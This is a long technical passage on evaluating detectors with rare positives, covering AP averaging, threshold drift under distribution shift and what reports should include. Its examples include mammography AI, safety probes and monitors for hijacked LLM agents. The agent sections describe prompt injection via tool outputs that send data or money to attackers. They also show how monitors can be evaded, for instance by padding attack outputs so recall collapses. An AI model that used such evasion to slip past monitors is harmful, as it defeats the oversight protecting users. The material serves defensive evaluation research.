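In a two-class example, each class has one positive and one negative. The positive scores 0.9 and the negative 0.8 in class A, and they score 0.4 and 0.3 in class B. Both APs are 1, so macro AP is 1. At a shared threshold of 0.9, class A has perfect precision and recall, but class B has no alerts, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined. At 0.4, mean recall is 1 and mean precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The step sum for the curve of mean precision against mean recall is 0.625 if undefined precision counts as 0, and 0.875 if it counts as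 1. Unlike macro AP, this curve depends on whether scores are comparable across classes.

Macro F1 has a similar ambiguity. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in published work. One takes the mean of the per-class F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then calculates F1 from those two averages. The second is never lower than the first and can be almost 0.5 higher.

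In one of their examples, a classifier labels 10,100 items as class a, of which only 100 are correct, and 100 items as class b, all correctly. Class a has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, while class b has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. F1 is 0.02 for both classes, so the mean F1 is also 0.02. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so the second formula, which takes the F1 of those two means, gives 0.505.

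The two formulas can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the classes' F1 scores because the other formula rewards classifiers whose errors are heavily skewed towards one class, and such skew is especially likely on imbalanced data.

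## Does a good area on shifted data mean usable alerts?

A good area on shifted data shows that a detector still ranks positives above negatives there, but not that its threshold still works. AUROC and AP combine results from every possible threshold, while a detector in use has only one, usually set on earlier data. If the scores drift, that threshold can give reviewers far too many false alerts or miss most positives, even when neither area changes.

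Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found this problem when they tested Google's mammogram reader in the background at 12 London screening sites. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older images. But in the first weeks it would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The threshold had been set using images taken around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. With a new threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human reader's 4.7% at both services.

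Ranking and thresholds can fail separately, as a simple model shows. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.645.

| Change in the new data | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.21 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 12.6% | 80% | 0.12 |
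| Only positives' scores fall, by 1 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 26% | 0.10 |

When all scores rise together, AP at a given prevalence stays the same, and raising the threshold restores the original results. When only the positives' scores fall, the false positive rate doesn't change, so monitoring it won't reveal the loss in performance, and no threshold can reverse that loss.

### Detecting hijacked AI agents

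*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, by Mahmoud Abbasi and colleagues, measures both kinds of failure. The agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or payment service. Instructions planted in a tool's output can hijack an agent and make it send data or money to an attacker. The detectors score the record of each finished session, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

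Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer in practice, so Abbasi and colleagues standardised AP to prevalences between 1% and 10%. They fixed each threshold at the level that flagged 80% of the positives in the training data.

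They used two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions from five domains: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. AgentDojo provides recorded runs of real models, of which they used 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign ones. These are the results on AgentDrift when the test sessions resemble the training sessions:

| Detector | AUROC | AP at 1% | AP at 2% | AP at 10% | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
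|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.083 |

The behaviour detector is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the length of the session. The second detector adds counts of the tools used. The sequence detector is a small neural network that processes the tool calls in order, and the text detector uses the words in the whole session. AlignmentCheck is a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It needed no training on either benchmark.

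At a 2% attack rate, the detector that combines behaviour and tools would produce about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones per 1,000 sessions, despite its respectable AUROC of 0.879. Its AP of 0.232 is three times its precision of 0.076 because AP also includes the higher precision near the top of the ranking.

AP can also be a poor guide to which detector gives better alerts at a particular threshold. AlignmentCheck's AP at 2% is less than half that of the detector combining behaviour and tools, but the two have almost the same recall and precision at these thresholds. The difference in AP comes from sessions higher up the list.

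### The mix of negatives

The false positive rate is an average over different kinds of negatives, so it changes with their mix. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector that combines behaviour and tools flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. In the test set, 27% of the negatives are hard, so the detector's overall false positive rate is 19.2%.

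At the same 2% attack rate, the detector's precision would be 0.117 if all the negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. Standardising AP to a fixed prevalence does not remove this effect, because it weights all negatives equally. Two test sets with the same prevalence but different shares of hard negatives can therefore give very different APs for the same detector, even if each kind of session looks the same in both.

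Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used widely varying negatives in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At a single threshold, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It detected 91% of short attack prompts.

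Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. If 1% of the harmless prompts are security questions and the rest are ordinary, about 11% of the alerts would be for real attacks. In a product for security engineers, where half the harmless prompts might be security questions, that share would fall to about 2%.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Five probes separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. At their original thresholds, they flagged 48 to 69 of 70 harmless prompts written to match harmful ones. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left a cross-validated error of 0.23 to 0.33, so the thresholds were not the only problem. An AUROC close to 1 against easy negatives is weak evidence of how well a detector ranks difficult ones.

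### New tools and new domains

Agents often gain new tools after a detector is trained. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions and left everything else unchanged:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
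| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The order of the three detectors reverses completely. The tool-based detectors lose their lead when about half the tool calls involve unknown tools. When 48% of the calls involve known tools, the detector that combines behaviour and tools has an AUROC of 0.825, about the same as the 0.830 of the detector that ignores tool names.

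The main cause is an input that was missing from the detectors' training data. The sequence detector represents every unknown tool with the same placeholder. No training session contained that placeholder, so training could not give it a useful value. Abbasi and colleagues then trained a version in which the placeholder randomly replaced 20% of the tool names. Its ranking still got much worse, with AUROC falling from 0.943 to 0.794, but the threshold kept the false positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

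A detector can also keep a high AUROC on shifted data while its threshold produces too many false alarms or misses many positives. In another experiment, the researchers left each of five domains out of training in turn and tested on it. A detector that converts the text of each step into numbers with a general-purpose language encoder kept an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959 in the unseen domains. But its false positive rate rose from 0.1% on familiar data to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. The threshold was too strict in banking and email, where recall fell to 0.345 and 0.620 respectively.

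For the detector that combines behaviour and tools, the false positive rate rose to 50–72% in the unseen domains. The researchers tried to correct the thresholds without labels by choosing ones that flagged the same share of 200 new sessions as before. This lowered that detector's average false positive rate to 22–31%. In a follow-up analysis at 2% prevalence, however, the sequence detector's recall fell to 12–27%. Matching the old alert rate limits the number of alerts to review but does not improve how well a detector ranks sessions.

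These are severe tests, because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common. A similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the behaviour detector and the one that adds tools. The experiments show how new tools can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A different benchmark

Every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that combines behaviour and tools flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alerts did not help tell the two apart.

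The task itself was learnable, since the same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The text detector did best on both benchmarks, but its AUROC was only 0.520 when it was trained on one and tested on the other. It had mostly learned patterns that came from how each benchmark was made. In AgentDojo, for instance, 99.6% of hijacked sessions contain at least one of five fixed attack phrases, and no benign sessions do.

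AlignmentCheck transferred much better, as the table shows for two language models running the same prompt:

| Language model | AUROC on AgentDojo | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |

Both versions use the monitor's own rule, which flags a session if it finds any suspicious step. Their AUROCs are nearly the same, but one would produce about nine false alerts for every true one and the other about two. The second version's precision is uncertain because there are only 392 benign sessions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. The advantage also disappears on AgentDrift, where the Claude version flags 31.3% of negatives and would have a precision of 0.054 if 2% of sessions were positive. Meta, which released the monitor, had evaluated the prompt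 on AgentDojo, so the results there may somewhat overstate its performance.

### Probes with a false-alarm budget

Teams that use activation probes often start from a limit on false alarms and look for the highest recall within it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes this way, with a recall target of 80%. One task was to recognise high-stakes requests, and the other was to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The figures are for monitors that combine a probe with features of the visible text:

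| Task | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Recall, 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |

Both monitors missed the target at both budgets. Part of the shortfall came from the threshold on high-stakes requests, which was much stricter than the budget required. The alerts could still be useful, since at 2% prevalence the 5% threshold for high-stakes requests would have a precision of about 0.67.

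The thresholds were cautious because Gao wanted 95% confidence that the actual false alarm rate was within the limit. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives. The chance that more than 5% of future negatives score higher is at most 0.95 to the power m, so 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 negatives. A 1% limit requires 299. One of Gao's other benchmarks had only 23 independent negatives for setting a threshold, too few even for a 10% limit, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

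The false-alarm guarantee holds only if new negatives resemble those used for calibration. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for a probe and 20.0% for the combined monitor. Gao calculates that the probe's excess would have had a probability of only about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold.

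The false alarm rate also depends on whether alarms are counted per attempt or per case, and an AUROC computed over single attempts does not measure the per-case rate. Gao's AgentDojo cases each include up to ten attempts at a task, and one alarm on a safe attempt counts against the whole case. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts would flag 40% of cases with ten safe attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

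Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds transfer from research data to real users' prompts. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to another, though not perfectly.

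Setting the threshold using real users' prompts cut this detector's false-alarm rate on Llama 2 from 23.6% to 5.4%, but average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the high recall under the old threshold therefore depended on exceeding the false-alarm budget.

Calibrating on negatives from the test domain can give any detector the intended false positive rate, even one that ranks at random. Recall at that rate shows whether the detector is useful. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), all the methods had false positive rates close to 5% after calibration on harmless prompts from the test domain, but their recall on unsafe prompts ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%.

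AUROC can still show which probe is better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes moved from one language model to another and found that recall at a 10% false positive rate ranked the methods in the same order as AUROC, but with larger gaps. On one dataset, recall was 86.0% for an ordinary probe on its own model and 55.4% for a probe transferred without adjustment.

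### Few positives in training, half in the test

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied a different kind of rarity, training probes to detect spam or dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positives. Using many negatives (1,750 for spam) worked better than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. On spam emails, the extra negatives raised the five best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.045 and their recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 0.093.

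However, half the examples in the test sets were positive. The precision of the alerts depends on the share of positives, although neither metric does. At that false positive rate, a probe with 80% recall would have a precision of 0.99 on the balanced test set, but 0.07 if one example in 1,000 were positive.

The choice of negatives probably made the spam test easier too. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to measure whether a probe could extract information the model already had, so they kept only emails the model classified correctly. This removed the legitimate emails that the model misclassified as spam, which would have been natural hard negatives.

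They also tested the email probes on text messages. With one to ten training positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC on the texts by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. Both changes are small, but someone who chose a training method by AUROC on this shifted data would have picked the one that caught less spam at that false positive rate.

### Setting a new threshold

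A threshold can also become unsuitable when only prevalence changes, because the same score then corresponds to a different chance of being positive. Suppose a missed positive is ten times as bad as a false alert, so we should flag any example with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being positive. A score that corresponds to a 50% chance on balanced data corresponds to only a 2% chance at 2% prevalence, so it should trigger an alert in the first setting but not the second.

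In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested this on 30 medical image tasks. For the 24 tasks with two classes, they tuned decision thresholds on balanced data, then changed the class ratio to as much as ten to one. The tuned thresholds were no longer the best for accuracy or F1, although AUROC was unaffected.

Their remedy needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labelled images. It recalibrates the scores on the old data, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one, and then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. This reduced the average cost of errors by 25% compared with no recalibration. Like any correction for prevalence alone, it can't account for a new scanner.

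In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. A single threshold flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE and 5.0% from Philips. Using a separate threshold for each type cut the overall share of images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers found from 109 to 111 out of 130.

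Those thresholds may perform slightly worse in use than in the study, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same images. Even with a new threshold, the system found only 77% of cancers on Philips machines, compared with 94% for the radiologists.

Local data are the most direct basis for a new threshold. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each of two British screening centres, and the researchers excluded those women from the test. But even a local threshold may stop working when the imaging software changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a UK programme in which the supplier's threshold would have called back 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a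 software upgrade on the mammography machines, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

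## What should an evaluation on rare positives report?

An evaluation should report one headline metric that fits how people will use the detector, plus a short, fixed list of other results. Evaluators should choose the headline metric before they see any results, because micro AP, macro AP and AUROC can each favour a different detector. Liu and colleagues regard such disagreement as normal, and ask which metrics evaluators should use to choose between models and which they should use only to explain the results.

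### Choosing the headline metric

Four questions settle most of the choice, and they apply equally to groups such as hospitals or languages.

1. What will people do with the scores? AP suits reviewers who work down a ranked list until they run out of time. If a service must find a set share of the positives, the false positive rate at that recall is a better headline. If the team can say what each kind of error costs, it can use net benefit, which subtracts the cost of false alerts from the gain from true ones. With no particular use in mind, AUROC is a reasonable default, as McDermott and colleagues advise.
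2. Do the classes share one threshold or queue? If they do, micro AP is the natural headline. If each class has its own threshold, an average of the separate APs is more appropriate.
3. Does missing a case from a rare class cost as much as missing one from a common class? If so, every positive should count equally, as in micro and support-weighted AP. With 2,000 positives in one class and 10 in another, macro AP counts each positive in the smaller class 200 times as much. A team that finds this excessive can weight each class's AP by its number of positives times the cost of missing one. If rare cases matter more but all classes share a queue, each class's recall at the shared threshold is a better guide than macro AP, which ignores the queue.
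4. What prevalence does the team expect in use? That becomes the reference prevalence for AP. If the team is unsure, a low and a high estimate will show whether the order of the detectors depends on it.

### The minimum report

Whatever the headline, readers need the following results to check it:

- The number of positives and negatives in each class and group. An AP is hard to interpret without the prevalence, and unreliable if it comes from a few positives. Baygin and colleagues also ask authors to state the independent unit, which may be the patient rather than the image.
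- The AP of each class and group, because an average can hide a class on which the detector fails.
- Micro and macro AP together, with support-weighted AP to show whether a difference comes from class sizes or from pooling. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (2025) reports both micro and macro scores over search queries.
- The AUROC of each class, because a clear drop on new data can't come from a change in prevalence alone. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports it alongside AP for each diagnosis.
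- AP at the same reference prevalence on every test set. Otherwise, a different share of positives can look like a better or worse detector.
- An interval for the difference between two detectors on the same examples. Their separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is clearly better.
- The result for the worst class or group, with its number of positives, so that readers can judge whether it may be low by chance.
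- Recall, precision and the number of alerts at one threshold chosen without the test data. Neither AP nor AUROC shows whether an old threshold still works.
- The AP estimator, the software version and the treatment of classes with no positives, since tools can give different areas for the same predictions.

### A specimen report

Suppose a detector scores messages for fraud, impersonation and links to malware. One team of moderators reviews all the alerts in a single queue and considers a missed message about equally harmful in every class. The evaluators therefore choose micro AP at the reference prevalence as their main metric.

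The familiar test set is a random sample of 100,000 messages from the platform that supplied the training data. The shifted set has 20,000 messages from a new platform. Each set contains 2,000 fraudulent messages, 200 impersonations and 10 malware links. The evaluators expect each class to be as common in use on the new platform as on the old one, so they use the familiar set's prevalences (2%, 0.2% and 0.01%) as the reference. All the figures are invented. The last three columns apply to one shared threshold, chosen before testing, and give false alerts per 100,000 messages and precision at the reference prevalence.

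| Class or average | Test set | Negatives | AUROC | AP (95% interval) | AP at reference prevalence | Recall | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (2,000 positives) | Familiar | 98,000 | 0.97 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 400 | 0.80 |
| | Shifted | 18,000 | 0.96 | 0.89 (0.88–0.90) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 544 | 0.73 |
| Impersonation (200) | Familiar | 99,800 | 0.95 | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 140 | 0.50 |
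| | Shifted | 19,800 | 0.94 | 0.66 (0.59–0.72) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 202 | 0.39 |
| Malware (10) | Familiar | 99,990 | 0.95 | 0.32 (0.11–0.64) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.25 |
| | Shifted | 19,990 | 0.95 | 0.41 (0.16–0.71) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 2,001 | 0.004 |
| Macro | Familiar | – | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| | Shifted | – | – | 0.65 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| Support-weighted | Familiar | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
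| | Shifted | – | – | 0.87 | 0.72 | – | – | – |
| Micro | Familiar | 297,790 | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 555 | 0.76 |
| | Shifted | 57,790 | – | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2,747 | 0.37 |

Ordinary AP is higher on the shifted set in every class, and macro AP rises from 0.55 to 0.65. This is because positives are about five times as common there, not because the detector improved. At the reference prevalence, AP falls in every class. The fall for malware, from 0.32 to 0.23, is weak evidence because it's based on only ten positives.

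Micro AP suggests a more serious problem, which is that scores are no longer comparable across classes. On the familiar set, micro AP is only 0.02 below support-weighted AP, but on the shifted set at the reference prevalence, micro AP is 0.44 and support-weighted AP is 0.72. The threshold results suggest that malware is the source of the problem. Malware scores have risen, so the old threshold now catches eight of the ten malware links instead of five, but false malware alerts have risen from 15 to 2,001. Flagging malware at this threshold is worthwhile only if missing a malware link is at least 250 times as bad as checking a false alert. AUROC for malware doesn't show the problem, because it is 0.95 on both sets.

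Now suppose the evaluators also test the detector currently in use on the shifted set. At the reference prevalence, they could write:

> We chose micro AP in advance because one team reviews all the alerts. The new detector's micro AP is 0.09 lower than the current detector's (95% interval 0.08 to 0.10 lower), so we don't recommend switching yet. Its macro AP is 0.05 higher, but the interval is wide (0.01 lower to 0.11 higher), mainly because there are only ten malware messages.

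They should then explain why the two averages disagree. If the new detector also has the higher support-weighted AP, pooling must have caused the reversal, and recalibrating the malware scores might change the decision. If the current detector scores higher, the class weights alone are enough to reverse the order, because the new detector does better on rare classes and worse on common ones. If nobody has decided how the detector will be used, the authors should report that neither detector is better overall and say which use would suit each.

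### How published guidance compares

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* ends with seven recommendations, which overlap with much of the minimum report:

1. Report AUROC, prevalence-standardised AP and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates.
2. Describe the negatives, and give the false positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each kind of attack.
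3. Report what share of the tool calls in each test involve tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Set thresholds without test data and show how they perform on every test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool information during training.
5. Compare the detector with a simple one that reads the text, and alter any cues that an attacker controls.
6. For every test on a new benchmark, also train a detector on that benchmark to check that the task is learnable. State how failed attacks are labelled.
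7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their own decision rules.

Several of these deal with weaknesses in the test data that no choice of average can fix. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried each attack, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that combines behaviour and tools, and to zero for the sequence detector. Both had relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can change, though the researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still work. Labelling also matters, since counting failed attacks as negatives raised the combined detector's AUROC on the new benchmark from 0.473 to 0.626.

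*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader framework for image analysis, which 73 experts developed through repeated rounds of voting. Users first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", including whether classes are equally important and whether class prevalences in the test set match those in deployment. A decision tree then leads them to suitable metrics. The framework follows the same principle as the four questions above, in much more detail.

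For classifying whole images, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend AUROC by default and AP as an alternative in some cases. They always recommend a threshold-free metric for each class, and a weighted average if some classes matter more than others. Their framework is for biomedical images, but according to its companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, the underlying pitfalls also occur in other fields. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) largely blame poor validation for the failure of most new medical AI methods to reach clinical practice in their later commentary, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*.

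Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPRC for models that support medical decisions. Their guidance, which appeared in The Lancet Digital Health as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), instead calls for AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit:

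net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors would act. Van Calster and colleagues apply net benefit to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, so each false positive cancels a ninth of the benefit of a true positive. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Performing advanced surgery on everyone would give 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.428. The model's AUROC was 0.91, but at this threshold its advantage over operating on everyone is equivalent to treating only about 1.4 more malignant tumours per 100 women.

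Critics object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, ignores true negatives and mixes the quality of a ranking with its usefulness. The point about true negatives is not decisive, since the formula for net benefit also contains only true and false positives. The main difference is that the user sets the weight of a false positive in net benefit, while in AP the weight depends on prevalence and the error's rank. Net benefit is therefore better for deciding whether to use a model, if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and the relative harm of each type of error is known. AP is still useful when scores are not probabilities or reviewers can check only the top of a list.

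Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support reporting AUPRC alongside AUROC. They surveyed 28 papers on models that analyse electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Of these papers, 25 used macro AUROC as their headline metric, 10 gave no results for individual tasks and 12 gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Berger and colleagues recommend treating macro averages as a coarse summary, reporting both AUROC and AUPRC for each label, and using confidence intervals and paired comparisons.

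Their own tests show that AUPRC can reveal large differences between methods with similar AUROCs. For one conduction disorder, all six methods had an AUROC of at least 0.973, but their AUPRCs ranged from 0.676 to 0.970. An untrained network with random weights had a lower AUROC than the trained model CLOCS (0.973 against 0.984) but a much higher AUPRC (0.880 against 0.676).

The four sets of advice differ most on AP and on classes with few positives:

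| | Hijacked-agent study | Maier-Hein and colleagues | Van Calster and colleagues | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Report with AP | Default | Essential | Report for each label |
| AP or AUPRC | Report at stated prevalences | Alternative in some cases | Avoid | Report for each label |
| Few positives | Intervals from the full test set | Intervals for all metrics | Early advice: at least 100 to 200 | Exclude the label |
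| Results at a threshold | Precision at a threshold set without test data | Metrics for each class, if there is a decision rule | Net benefit at thresholds based on costs | Precision, recall and similar measures, if the use is known |

The disagreement arises partly because the papers consider different tasks. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives are not well defined. Maier-Hein and colleagues rule out AUROC for object detection for that reason and recommend AP or a related score. The hijacked-agent study and Van Calster and colleagues both deal with yes-or-no outcomes, so neither addresses how to average over classes.

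Excluding rare labels can change which model scores highest. In one ECG test, the model MERL had the highest macro AUROC, 0.853, and KED had 0.851. After Berger and colleagues removed four labels with fewer than 10 positives each, KED led MERL, 0.862 to 0.847. In the specimen, raising the minimum from 10 positives to 11 would remove malware and increase macro AP on the familiar set from 0.55 to 0.67. Evaluators should therefore fix the minimum in advance. They should also state how many positives the detector found in any class they leave out, because the rarest class may be the most serious.

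### Does a long list invite cherry-picking?

Reporting many numbers gives authors more chances to find a flattering one. If two detectors are equally good and an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparently significant difference is 64%. The chance is lower when the metrics are related, as the three averages of AP are, but it can still be substantial. Publishing a single number doesn't solve the problem, because the author may have chosen it after calculating all 20.

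A fixed list of what to report makes omissions easier to notice, and choosing the headline metric in advance prevents authors from promoting whichever result looks best. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the protocol before the study, and sharing code and data where possible, to discourage what they call "performance hacking". Berger and colleagues want researchers in a field to agree on a core set of labels, so that authors can't select the ones that suit their method. Authors who make several comparisons can use the Holm correction, as Abbasi and colleagues did. It requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows.

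Abbasi and colleagues also registered their plan for testing AlignmentCheck, the ready-made monitor, before running the test. They predicted that even the upper limit of its precision would stay below 0.5 at a 2% attack rate on both benchmarks. The prediction was correct for the Llama version but not for the Claude version on AgentDojo. They reported the failed prediction and acknowledged that they had written or revised many of their other plans after seeing some results.

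Even when authors plan an evaluation in advance, they can choose the wrong headline metric, for example if the moderators later decide to give each class its own queue. The authors should then report the original headline metric first, then the new one and the reason for the change. Where privacy allows, they can also publish each example's scores, labels and group so readers can calculate any metric the report leaves out.
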